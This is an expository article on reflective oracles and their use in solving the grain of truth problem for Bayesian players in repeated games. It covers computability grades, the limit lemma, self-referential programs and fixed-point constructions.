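# The Computability of Reflective Oracles and the Search for Computable Solutions to the Grain of Truth Problem

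## The grain of truth problem and the levels of computability

The grain of truth problem, from game theory, concerns two players who repeatedly play the same game. Neither knows the other's strategy, so each starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the strategies the other might follow. Each player updates this belief by Bayes' rule as they observe moves, and always makes the move that is best according to the current belief. The problem is to find a large set of strategies such that players who have beliefs over the set and play optimally will themselves follow strategies in the set. Without such a set, a player may face an opponent whose behaviour the player's belief ruled out from the start.

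Economists raised the problem in the early 1990s. The first general solution came more than two decades later and relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may consult it too. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, and it remains open how far something computable could replace one.

### Beliefs that contain the truth

Kalai and Lehrer explained why such a set is desirable in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players know their own payoffs, hold subjective beliefs about each other's strategies and maximise expected utility in an infinitely repeated game. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players chose, Bayesian updating leads in the long run to accurate prediction of future play. The players must then eventually play according to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies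 in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the discussion-paper version, Kalai and Lehrer described the two-player condition with a phrase that is still used. A belief contains a grain of truth if it assigns positive probability to the strategy the opponent chose.

Any positive weight on the opponent's true strategy is enough. Suppose that strategy is deterministic and the player's belief gives it weight w. Then the belief gives the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least w, however long the game lasts. Each round in which the belief gives the actual move a probability of one half or less at least halves the probability of the sequence, so there can be at most log₂(1/w) such rounds. If w is 1/1000, there are at most nine.

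Kalai and Lehrer assumed a grain of truth, and whether optimising players can have one is a separate question. Player A's optimal strategy depends on A's belief about B. For that belief to contain a grain of truth, it must give positive weight to B's optimal strategy, which depends on B's belief about A. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the problem, in a form that goes back to a 2009 list of open questions by Marcus Hutter, as finding a large class of strategies that contains the Bayesian players who give positive weight to the members of that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require that a player's belief never give probability zero to anything that has a positive probability of happening, whatever strategies from the class the others play, and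 that some optimal strategy for that belief lie in the class. A stronger version requires the belief to give positive weight to the true situation.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the class to be large. For any Nash equilibrium, both demands hold if each player's class contains only that player's equilibrium strategy, but then nobody learns anything. The class of all strategies contains every optimal reply, but it is uncountable, so no probability assignment can give positive weight to every strategy in it.

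### Grim triggers and tit for tat

One small class that works goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Leike uses (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates until round t ends or either player defects, whichever comes first, and defects in every later round. The strategy g_0 always defects, and g_∞ never defects first. The class consists of all the g_t, including g_∞.

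For any belief a player holds over this class, the best response is also in the class. Once somebody has defected, every g_t the opponent might be playing will defect forever, so the only sensible reply is to defect forever too. Before that point, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever, and each possible answer is one of the g_t.

Suppose everyone has cooperated so far, and a player is deciding whether to defect now or wait one more round. Waiting lowers the current payoff by 1/4 whatever the opponent does (3/4 instead of 1, or 0 instead of 1/4). It raises the next round's payoff by 3/4, but only if the opponent cooperates in both rounds. If payoffs are discounted by a factor β per round, waiting is better when the probability of those two cooperative moves exceeds 1/(3β), which is about 0.37 for β = 0.9. A player may also have to compare longer delays, but each of them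 is again some g_t.

The belief has to cover the whole class. Suppose β is 0.9 and each player gives 95% probability to the other playing g_10 and 5% to g_∞. The best reply is to defect one round before g_10 would, which is g_9. Both players reason this way and defect in round 10. Each has then seen a defection that their belief gave probability zero, so Bayes' rule is undefined. This cannot happen if both beliefs give positive weight to every g_t. Play then converges to an equilibrium in which either both players cooperate forever or both defect forever after some finite time.

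Adding tit for tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's previous move, breaks this arrangement. Suppose a player gives tit for tat a probability of 20% and g_0 (always defect) 80%, again with β = 0.9. Cooperating in round 1 and then playing the best response to whichever strategy the opponent is using has a total discounted value of 3.30. Defecting forever is worth 2.65. The best plan, worth about 3.42, is to defect in round 1 and, if the opponent cooperated in that round, to cooperate from round 2 on, accepting one round of retaliation. No grim trigger does this, because a grim trigger never returns to cooperation. Tit for tat does not do it either, because it opens by cooperating. Giving the other g_t a small probability would not change the ranking.

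So the optimal reply is outside the class. Some beliefs over the enlarged class still have best replies inside it, but this is no longer guaranteed for every belief. One could add the new strategy, but the best replies to beliefs that include it may again lie outside the class, and there is no guarantee that repeating this step ever ends.

### Impossibility results

For a long time, most results on the problem were negative. Nachbar (1996) pointed to a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation. Players who optimise and are cautious enough to consider many strategies may fail to learn to predict each other. Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Each of two players picks a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player predicts that the first will show heads, she shows tails. But if the first player predicts that,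 he also shows tails, and her prediction is wrong.

In the form that Leike gives it, Nachbar's theorem covers repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant move and in which a player who commits to one fixed move can guarantee strictly less than the minmax payoff, the least to which an opponent can hold that player down. In such a game no class of strategies has all of the following properties:

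- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the moves.
- For every randomising strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal reply in the class.

The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in a single round. This is part of why the class of grim trigger strategies could contain a best response to any prior over the class.

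Foster and Young (2001) took a different approach, perturbing each player's payoffs by small random real numbers. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. After the perturbation, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them doesn't exploit a predictable opponent and so isn't playing rationally.

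Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used them to build a class that contains all computable strategies and the optimal replies to beliefs over the class. That paper concentrated on players who do not know which game they are in, and who learn by drawing a hypothesis at random from their belief and acting on it for a while. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, later judged that it had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. Their paper adds the case of Bayesian players in a known repeated game.

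### Why the reasoner outgrows its class

In the tit for tat example, the optimal reply fell outside a very small class, but rich classes have the problem more systematically. Suppose the class contains everything a computer program could do, and an agent gives positive weight to every computable environment. The environment here is everything the agent faces, opponents included. Leike proves that such an agent cannot be computable. The proof assumes that it is and constructs an environment in which it does badly.

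The environment runs a copy of the agent's program alongside the agent. It gives a reward of 0 each round as long as the agent does what the program does. If the agent ever does something else, it gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on. Because the agent's program is computable, so is this environment, and it has some weight w > 0 in the agent's belief. The agent follows its program and receives only zeros, so it learns to expect them, and the value it assigns to continuing falls towards 0. The value of deviating never drops below w, because this environment fits everything observed so far perfectly and its weight cannot have fallen. An optimal agent would therefore eventually deviate, but this agent always does what its program does, so it is not optimal.

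An optimal reasoner over a class of programs usually needs more computing power than any program in the class. Otherwise, the class would contain a program that simulates the reasoner and works against it. The grim triggers avoid this problem because they are too simple to simulate other players. A rich class with a grain of truth has to avoid the gap in computing power between reasoner and class in some other way, and measuring that gap requires finer distinctions than "computable" and "not computable".

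### Programs that flip coins

The usual formal model of a program is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A *probabilistic Turing machine* can also flip any number of fair coins. For example, a machine that flips two coins and outputs 1 if both land heads, and 0 otherwise, outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Such machines are a natural way to represent randomised strategies. The machine takes the history so far as input and outputs the next move, and multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of a whole sequence.

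A program may never halt, so the probabilities of its possible outputs can sum to less than 1. For example, a machine might flip a fair coin, output 1 on heads and loop forever on tails. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 0, which sum to only 1/2. A *semimeasure* allows for this missing probability. It assigns to each finite string x a number ν(x) that is at least the sum of ν(xa) over all symbols a that could come next. In a probability measure, the two are equal.

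How well can a program determine such a probability? Computability theorists distinguish several grades.

A quantity is *estimable* if a program can approximate it to any precision fixed in advance. For example, the probability that the first head in a series of fair coin flips comes on an even-numbered flip is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ⋯ = 1/3. After n terms the error is at most 4⁻ⁿ, so a program can calculate how many terms to add for a given precision.

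A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, possibly without ever knowing how close it has come. For example, number all programs 1, 2, 3, … and let H be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every program i that eventually halts. To approximate H, we can run all the programs in parallel and add 2⁻ⁱ whenever program i halts. The total converges to H from below, but we can't tell from it whether a low-numbered program that is still running will later halt and add a large term. H is not estimable, because estimating it to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. Given an estimate accurate to within 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹, we could run the programs until the total was within 2⁻ⁱ of H. Any of the first i programs still running would then never halt, since halting would add at least 2⁻ⁱ to the total.

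Probabilistic machines that consult no oracle belong to this level. To approximate the probability that a machine outputs 1, a program can run the machine for k steps on every sequence of k coin flips and compute the fraction of sequences that have led to a 1. As k grows, this fraction rises to the true probability. Wyeth and colleagues also prove the converse, that any semimeasure whose next-symbol probabilities a program can approximate from below is produced by some probabilistic machine. The machine treats its coin flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. As the approximations rise, it assigns more of the interval to each symbol, and it outputs a symbol once the digits place the point in a part assigned to that symbol. If the point lies in a part that is never assigned, the machine runs forever. If the machine halts with probability one, the unassigned part has length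 zero, so lower bounds on the other symbols' probabilities give an upper bound on each symbol's probability, which makes the probabilities estimable.

A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually converges to it, without indicating when the guesses have become good. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. One can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but as long as it is "no", an observer cannot tell whether it is final. In general, the guesses may rise and fall many times. This often happens with a Bayesian reasoner's probabilities, because a conditional probability is a ratio, which can move either way as the estimates of its numerator and denominator both increase. Leike and colleagues compare limit computation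 to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time and which gives a nearly correct answer if it has run for long enough, though one doesn't know how long that is.

### The arithmetical hierarchy and the limit lemma

Logicians classify sets of whole numbers by the form of the condition for membership. Numbering programs extends this classification to sets of programs. A set is Σ₁ if n belongs exactly when some k passes a check on n and k that a program can always complete. The halting programs form a Σ₁ set, since program n halts exactly when it stops within k steps for some k. The complements of Σ₁ sets are the Π₁ sets, where n belongs exactly when every k passes such a check. The programs that run forever form a Π₁ set. The sets that are both Σ₁ and Π₁ are called Δ₁, and they are exactly the sets a program can decide. Whether or not n belongs to a Δ₁ set, some k confirms the answer,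 so a program can try each k in turn against both checks until it finds one that does.

One level up, the questions have two quantifiers. A set is Σ₂ if n belongs to it exactly when there exists an a such that, for all b, some checkable condition on n, a and b holds. The programs that halt on only finitely many inputs form a Σ₂ set, because for each such program there is a bound such that, for every larger input and every number of steps, the program has not stopped. Π₂ sets reverse the order of the quantifiers, as in "for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped". A set is Δ₂ if it is both Σ₂ and Π₂.

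Joseph Shoenfield proved that the Δ₂ sets are exactly the limit-computable ones, a result called the *limit lemma*. Every limit-computable set is Δ₂ because the computable guesses about each n eventually stop changing. So n belongs to the set exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes" (a Σ₂ condition), and also exactly when for every stage there is a later guess of "yes" (a Π₂ condition).

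For the other direction, suppose a set is Δ₂. Then both "n belongs" and "n does not belong" have the form "there exists an a such that a computable condition holds for all b". A halting oracle, a device that settles whether any given program halts, can settle whether the condition holds for all b for a particular a, because a program that searches for a counterexample halts exactly if there is one. So a program with a halting oracle can try values of a for both statements in turn until one succeeds. A program without the oracle can approximate this procedure. At stage k, it runs the procedure for k steps, replacing each oracle answer with the guess "yes if the program stops within k steps, otherwise no". The original procedure uses only finitely many oracle answers, and the guess for each eventually becomes correct and stays correct. From some stage on, the approximation therefore matches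 the original run, so its output converges to the right answer.

The same equivalence holds for probabilities and other real numbers. A program can produce guesses that converge to a number exactly when a program with a halting oracle could estimate that number. Leike calls the limit-computable sets the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach, and he requires any ideal of a perfect agent to be at least limit-computable.

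The hierarchy measures how much harder a reasoner is to compute than its environment. If an agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and always responds, then a strategy within any fixed ε of optimal is computable (Δ₁), but Leike's bound for an exactly optimal strategy is only Δ₂. The difference comes from ties. A program can discover that one move is better than another by computing both values closely enough, but no finite amount of computing will show that two values are equal. For AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent with a belief over all computable environments and some others, the bound is also one level lower for a nearly optimal strategy (Δ₂) than for an exactly optimal one (Δ₃).

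### Programs with their own source code

Strategies that reason about each other need some way to refer to each other and to themselves. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* makes this possible. For every program F that takes two inputs, there is a program p that does on each input x whatever F does on the pair (p, x), so a programmer can always write a program as though it had its own source code. But if each player's program simply runs the other's to see what it will do, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither ever moves.

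For any program q, let h(q) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs q on q's own text to get a result r, and then runs F on (r, x). This text can be produced mechanically from q, so some program d computes h. Let p be h(d), the output of d on its own text. On input x, p runs d on d's text, which yields p, and then runs F on (p, x).

The theorem gives a short proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose some program could decide, for every program, whether it halts. We could then write a program that obtains its own source, applies the decision procedure to it, and loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such decision procedure exists. The same problem arises for any device that predicts what programs will do if the programs can consult it, because a program can look up the prediction about itself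 and do the opposite. A reflective oracle must also answer queries about such a program, and it avoids the contradiction by answering at random.

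## How a shared reflective oracle supplies a grain of truth

A reflective oracle is a device that programs can query about the outputs of programs, including programs that use the same oracle. A query is, roughly, the question of whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle answers 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and it may answer at random. Its answers to separate queries are independent, even if the queries are identical, so the probabilities with which it answers 1 to each possible query describe it completely.

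### The two conditions

Write P₁ for the probability that T outputs 1 on input x when T's own queries go to this oracle, and P₀ for the probability that T outputs 0. Leike and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query (T, x, p):

- If P₁ > p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If P₀ > 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

If T always halts with a 0 or a 1, then P₀ = 1 − P₁, and the second condition applies exactly when P₁ < p. The oracle then has a choice only when p = P₁, where it may randomise. If T runs forever with positive probability, P₁ and P₀ sum to less than 1, and the oracle has a choice for every p from P₁ to 1 − P₀. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise loops, the oracle must answer 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above 3/4. For p from 1/2 to 3/4, it may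 give either answer or randomise.

This second kind of freedom exists because no such oracle could report whether a program loops. Fallenstein pointed out in a forum post, *Multibit reflective oracles*, that the argument for the undecidability of the halting problem applies here too. Taylor, writing under her forum name jessicata (2015), explains in the overview *Forum Digest* that an earlier version of the definition required the answer 0 for any program that does not halt with every possible oracle. The later rule made it much simpler to define a reasoner that holds a belief over all programs.

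The oracle's answers must fit P₁ and P₀, which themselves depend on those answers because T may query the oracle. So the definition doesn't provide a way to find the answers, and it isn't obvious that any oracle satisfies it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proved in *Reflective Oracles* that one exists, and Leike and colleagues later showed that one is limit-computable.

### A program that does the opposite

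Let T be a program that asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem guarantees that T exists.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. T always halts, and it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If a were less than 1/2, T would output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The first condition would then require the answer 1 with certainty, so a would have to be 1.
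- If a were greater than 1/2, T would output 0 with probability greater than 1/2. The second condition would then require a to be 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a must be 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer this query 0 or 1 with equal probability. This answer is consistent because T then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals p, so neither condition applies.

The definition lets the oracle randomise at the threshold in any proportion, but here the program's behaviour fixes the proportion. If T used p = 1/3 in its query instead, the same argument would give 1 − a = 1/3, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 2/3. The oracle still answers correctly about T at every other value of p. For the original program, it always answers 1 at p = 0.49 and 0 at p = 0.51.

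A program that repeats the oracle's answer, rather than reversing it, outputs 1 with probability a, and the conditions hold if a is 0, 1/2 or 1. The definition doesn't favour any of these values, so there are many reflective oracles, and their answers differ for some programs.

### One cutoff or many

The definition of Leike and colleagues allows the oracle to give inconsistent answers about programs that may loop. If a program never halts, P₁ and P₀ are both 0, and the oracle could answer 0 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.8, as though the probability of a 1 were both below 0.2 and above 0.8.

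Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which they call a *step* reflective oracle. Each program and input must have a single cutoff q between P₁ and 1 − P₀. The oracle always answers 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and it may randomise only at p = q. For a program that always halts, q must equal P₁, and the two definitions agree.

Wyeth and colleagues attribute the stricter version to Fallenstein and colleagues, but the main definition in the 2015 paper covers only programs that halt with probability one and does not include the single cutoff. The existence proof in the paper's appendix does construct a step oracle, since it assigns each program a single number between P₁ and 1 − P₀ and uses this number as the cutoff. But the proof ends with the two weaker conditions, which Leike and colleagues then adopted.

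The cutoff matters more when a program can output more than two symbols. Suppose a program meant to choose between rock, paper and scissors never halts. With a separate query for each symbol, an oracle might use a cutoff of 1 for all three, which would make each one certain. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add the symbol to the query and require the symbols' cutoffs to sum to 1.

### Completing a program that may not halt

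The cutoffs turn every program into a proper probability distribution, called its *completion*. For example, the earlier program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, outputs 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loops. If its cutoff is 0.6, its completion outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has divided the 0.25 probability of looping between the two outputs, adding 0.10 to 1 and 0.15 to 0.

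Any program with access to the oracle can find the cutoff by binary search. For example, if the oracle answers 1 at p = 1/2, the cutoff is at least 1/2. If it then answers 0 at 3/4, 0 at 5/8 and 1 at 9/16, the cutoff is between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each query halves the interval, so n queries determine the cutoff to within 2⁻ⁿ. If a query is exactly at the cutoff, the answer may be random, but either answer keeps the cutoff at one end of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it.

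The search only passes the program's text to the oracle and never runs the program, so it finishes even if the program would loop or query the oracle about the searcher. In the terms of the previous section, completions are estimable for any program with access to the oracle.

Under the definition of Leike and colleagues, the search may reach a different limit each time it runs. If an oracle answers every query about a never-halting program with a fair coin flip, each answer sets one binary digit of the limit at random, so the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability as the expected value of the limit, which is 1/2 in this example. The stricter definition makes this averaging unnecessary.

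A program can also sample from a completion, and so play the strategy it describes. It picks a random point between 0 and 1 and compares it with the narrowing interval around the cutoff. It outputs 1 once the point is below the interval and 0 once the point is above it, and one of these eventually happens with probability one.

For a fixed reflective oracle, the strategy class consists of the completions of all programs that can query it. Each program takes the history of play x as input and outputs the next move. Any output that isn't a legal move counts as not halting. The class contains every computable strategy, because completion doesn't change a program that always halts.

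The class is also easy to list. A program can list all programs, and completion ensures that each one corresponds to a strategy. Without completion, assigning weights to all computable strategies would first require picking out the programs that always halt, which no program can do.

### Choosing the best move with one query

A class with a grain of truth must also contain optimal replies. Suppose a player has two moves, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. If the player believes that the opponents follow strategies in the class, completion gives the probability of every future move. The player can then calculate the expected discounted reward over a finite number of rounds, assuming the best choice at each step, and bound what the remaining rounds could add. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, looking 44 rounds ahead determines the value to within 1%. The player can therefore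 estimate both values with the oracle.

This isn't enough to choose a move, because no amount of estimation will show that two values are equal. Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to decide with a single query. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2.

This probability is greater than 1/2 if α is better, less than 1/2 if β is better, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The player queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and plays α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If one move is better, the answer always identifies it. If they tie, the oracle may randomise, but either move is optimal, so the player doesn't need to detect ties. With more than two moves, the player compares the first two, then the chosen move with the next one, and so on.

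In a one-shot decision, E can simulate the world once with each action, record the utilities u₁ and u₀, and output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, without estimating the values. Averaged over the simulations' random events, this gives the right probability. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a choice between $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If the utilities are 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes the $20.

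In matching pennies, this rule produces the equilibrium. Let 1 stand for heads. The first player wins if the coins match, so heads is better for him if the second player is more likely to play heads. His program E₁ therefore runs her program and copies its output. She wins if the coins differ, so her program E₂ runs his program and reverses the output. Suppose she plays heads with a probability above 1/2. Then the oracle must answer 1 to his query, and he always plays heads. E₂ then always outputs 0, so the oracle must answer 0 to her query and she always plays tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so she plays heads exactly half the time. If he favoured either side, the oracle's answer to her query would be fixed and she would always play the same side, so he must also play heads half the time.

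Each player's program makes a single oracle query and stops instead of simulating the other's program, which avoids an infinite regress of simulations. The programs don't flip coins, so the players' randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that players who choose this way in a one-shot game play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the reflection conditions for their queries.

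Every belief has a deterministic optimal strategy, but Leike and colleagues note that such strategies typically can't be computed with a reflective oracle. The optimal strategies in the class may instead use the oracle's random answers to choose between tied actions.

### A belief that belongs to its own class

The remaining ingredient is a belief that covers the whole class. List the strategies in the class as π₁, π₂, … and give them positive weights w₁, w₂, …. Let πᵢ(h) be the probability that πᵢ makes all the moves attributed to its player in the history h, given the other players' moves. According to Bayes' rule, a player with these weights predicts the next move a with probability

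Σ wᵢ πᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢ πᵢ(h),

where ha is the history h followed by a.

To calculate an optimal reply, the player must be able to estimate this prediction using the oracle. With weights such as wᵢ = 2⁻ⁱ, the first n strategies determine both sums to within 2⁻ⁿ, and the denominator is never zero because the class contains a strategy that picks every move at random. The player can therefore make this estimate, and the mixture is itself a strategy in the class.

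Theorists usually prefer weights that favor strategies with shorter descriptions, but these are harder to handle because they are only lower semicomputable and sum to less than 1. Approximations of the ratio may therefore rise and fall, whereas the usual sampling method requires approximations that only rise. It is then unclear whether any program samples from the mixture, and without such a program the oracle has nothing to complete.

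Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that refers to its own completion. By the recursion theorem, Q can use its own text. After history h, it outputs move a with probability

Σ wᵢ πᵢ(ha) / Q̄(h),

where Q̄(h) is the probability that the completion of Q assigns to the player's moves in h. The numerator is approximable from below, as before. The denominator is now estimable, because Q can find it by binary search, using oracle queries about itself. The ratio is therefore approximable from below, and Q can sample from it. There is no vicious circle, because Q̄(h) depends only on what Q does after histories shorter than h, and Q never has to run itself.

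These probabilities never add up to more than 1. Suppose that Q̄(h) is at least Σ wᵢ πᵢ(h), which is true at the start of the game, where Q̄ is 1 and the weights sum to at most 1. Then Q's probabilities after h sum to at most 1, and completion can only raise each of them. Multiplying by Q̄(h) cancels the denominator, so

Q̄(ha) ≥ Σ wᵢ πᵢ(ha).

The same bound therefore holds after the next move, and after every later one.

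For example, suppose the class contains two strategies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and "always tails" with weight 1/4. In round 1, Q outputs heads with probability 1/2 and tails with probability 1/4, and otherwise loops. Suppose the oracle completes this to 0.6 and 0.4. If the player being predicted chooses heads, Q outputs heads in round 2 with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and tails with probability 0. The oracle's completion can only raise the probability of heads, so two heads in a row have probability at least 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) = 0.5, which is the weight of "always heads". Dividing by 0.6 cancels the extra 0.1 that the oracle added in round 1, so the bound stays at 0.5 however long the game lasts.

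The completion of Q is a strategy in the class, and for every i, it gives each history at least wᵢ times the probability that πᵢ gives it. Wyeth and colleagues call such a strategy *dominant*. This meaning is unrelated to dominance in game theory. If the weights sum to less than 1, the completion may differ from the weighted mixture, but learning only requires the lower bound.

### The grain of truth

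Suppose that every player uses the same reflective oracle, knows the game, and predicts each opponent with the dominant mixture. Each player's environment then consists of the game and copies of the mixture. Its probabilities are estimable with the oracle, so the one-query rule gives each player an optimal strategy in the class. The mixture therefore gives every opponent's strategy positive weight, so no player assigns probability zero to something that can happen. This is the grain of truth property. The class also contains every computable strategy.

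Each player's optimal reply still depends on a belief that covers the other player's reply. This circular requirement can be met because the members of the class are programs with access to the oracle, and such programs can also predict the class and reply optimally to it. A reasoner therefore no longer needs more computing power than the members of its class.

The previous section described an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives reward only once the agent departs from the copy. Leike and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with a belief over all oracle-computable environments is itself oracle-computable, so such an environment can be built for it too. If the agent made every move with certainty, it would always match the copy, and deviating would eventually look better, so the agent would not be optimal. The optimal agent must therefore randomise in some rounds.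 The copy's oracle queries get independent answers, so the two can make different moves in those rounds.

Leike and colleagues had worked out most of this. Their mixture ranged over environments rather than opponents' strategies, and it already used the completed probability of the shorter history as its denominator. They stated that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem for repeated games followed immediately. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the strategy class the proof would need. The 2016 paper also claimed that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian, but this is unnecessary, because a player whose belief dominates the class learns to predict any strategy in it, whatever the opponent's reasons for playing it.

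Wyeth and colleagues define the class, write out the program Q and check the theorem's conditions. They also allow players to have different sets of moves. They use a single oracle for all players, since separate oracles would not work if a program using one needed to query it about programs using another. Every symbol in the shared oracle has a type, which determines the set of moves over which the oracle completes a program.

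Under these conditions, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian players in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game almost surely come to play approximately as they would in some approximate Nash equilibrium. Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply because the class violates its purity condition. The violation comes from a randomising strategy in the class that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore eventually makes a move to which this strategy gives probability zero.

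The convergence result for Bayesian players requires that they know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Each could do better by exploiting the other's predictability, but believes that any departure from their own pattern will very probably lead to zero reward forever. Staying with the pattern is optimal given these beliefs, so although the beliefs contain the truth, neither player gathers the evidence that would reveal it. For unknown games, Leike and colleagues therefore turned to players who act on randomly drawn hypotheses, which makes them explore.

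### One oracle for all players

This argument relies on the players using the same oracle. A strategy class is defined relative to an oracle, and the mixture built with one oracle need not cover strategies that use another. The classes can differ greatly because reflective oracles can complete non-halting programs in different ways. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any strategy, even an uncomputable one, there is a reflective oracle whose class contains it. That oracle only has to complete a never-halting program so that it plays the strategy.

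Suppose player A predicts B's moves in a two-move game using a mixture built from one reflective oracle, and B always makes the move A considers less likely. After n rounds, A's belief gives B's actual moves a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it contains no grain of truth. B could compute this strategy using some other reflective oracle.

Sharing an oracle also lets players coordinate. Suppose A and B each choose left or right, and both win if they choose the same side. Each asks the oracle which side is better, given what the other will do. The reflection conditions allow three outcomes: both go left, both go right, or each tosses a fair coin. These are the game's three Nash equilibria, and each occurs with some reflective oracle. If A and B used different oracles, A's could have both players going left and B's could have both going right. A would then go left and B would go right, each responding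 optimally to a false prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. So players who share an oracle play the same equilibrium in every such game without having to negotiate.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They think people should model each other as having roughly equal computing power, and that reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops, but they find it hard to justify the critical assumption that everyone uses the same one. They consider the assumption sensible for an agent predicting its own behaviour and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or cooperating parts of a single mind. They say their convergence result shows that Nash equilibria arise naturally only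 insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle.

Players do not always need to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every strategy with estimable probabilities is in the class of every reflective oracle, so a player with any such oracle can learn to predict an opponent who uses none. They leave open whether the classes share any other strategies. The optimal replies to the mixture are computed with a particular oracle and are not guaranteed to be in every oracle's class.

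## Constructing a reflective oracle by search in the limit

Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no method for finding one. A year later, Leike and colleagues described a program that searches for a reflective oracle and converges to one.

### Existence as a fixed point

The previous section's self-contradicting program, which asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite, illustrates the idea of the proof on a single query. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, the graph of correct answers against a is a horizontal line at height 1 for a below 1/2, a vertical segment at a = 1/2, where any answer is correct, and a horizontal line at height 0 for a above 1/2. The oracle is consistent where this graph meets the diagonal, because there the correct answer equals the answer given, and this happens at a =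 1/2.

The general proof does this for every query at once. It describes a candidate oracle by two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list, *query*, gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query (M, p), which is the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The second list, *eval*, gives a provisional probability that each M outputs 1. M is a program together with the entire contents of its memory, so the state of M after one step has its own entry in *eval*.

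For any pair of lists, the proof defines a set of revised pairs. The revised query(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if eval(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The revised eval(M) depends on the next step that M takes:

- If M halts, the revised value is its output, 0 or 1. If M halts with some other output, any value will do.
- If M takes an ordinary step to a state N, the revised value is eval(N).
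- If M flips a coin, the revised value is the average of eval over the two resulting states.
- If M queries the oracle, the revised value is again an average over the two resulting states, weighted by the probability that query assigns to each answer.

A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set of revisions, and its query list is a reflective oracle. At a fixed point, for every t, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most the probability that M does not output 0 within t steps. For t = 0 these bounds are 0 and 1. The bounds for t + 1 average the bounds for t over M's possible next states, with the same weights that eval uses, so if the bounds hold for t, they also hold for t + 1. As t grows, the bounds converge, so eval(M) lies between P₁ and 1 − P₀, where P₁ and P₀ are again the probabilities that M outputs 1 and 0. The revision rule for query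 then makes eval(M) the cutoff at which the oracle's answers change.

For a program that loops in a single state, the rule only requires eval(M) to equal itself, which leaves freedom in how the oracle completes programs that never halt.

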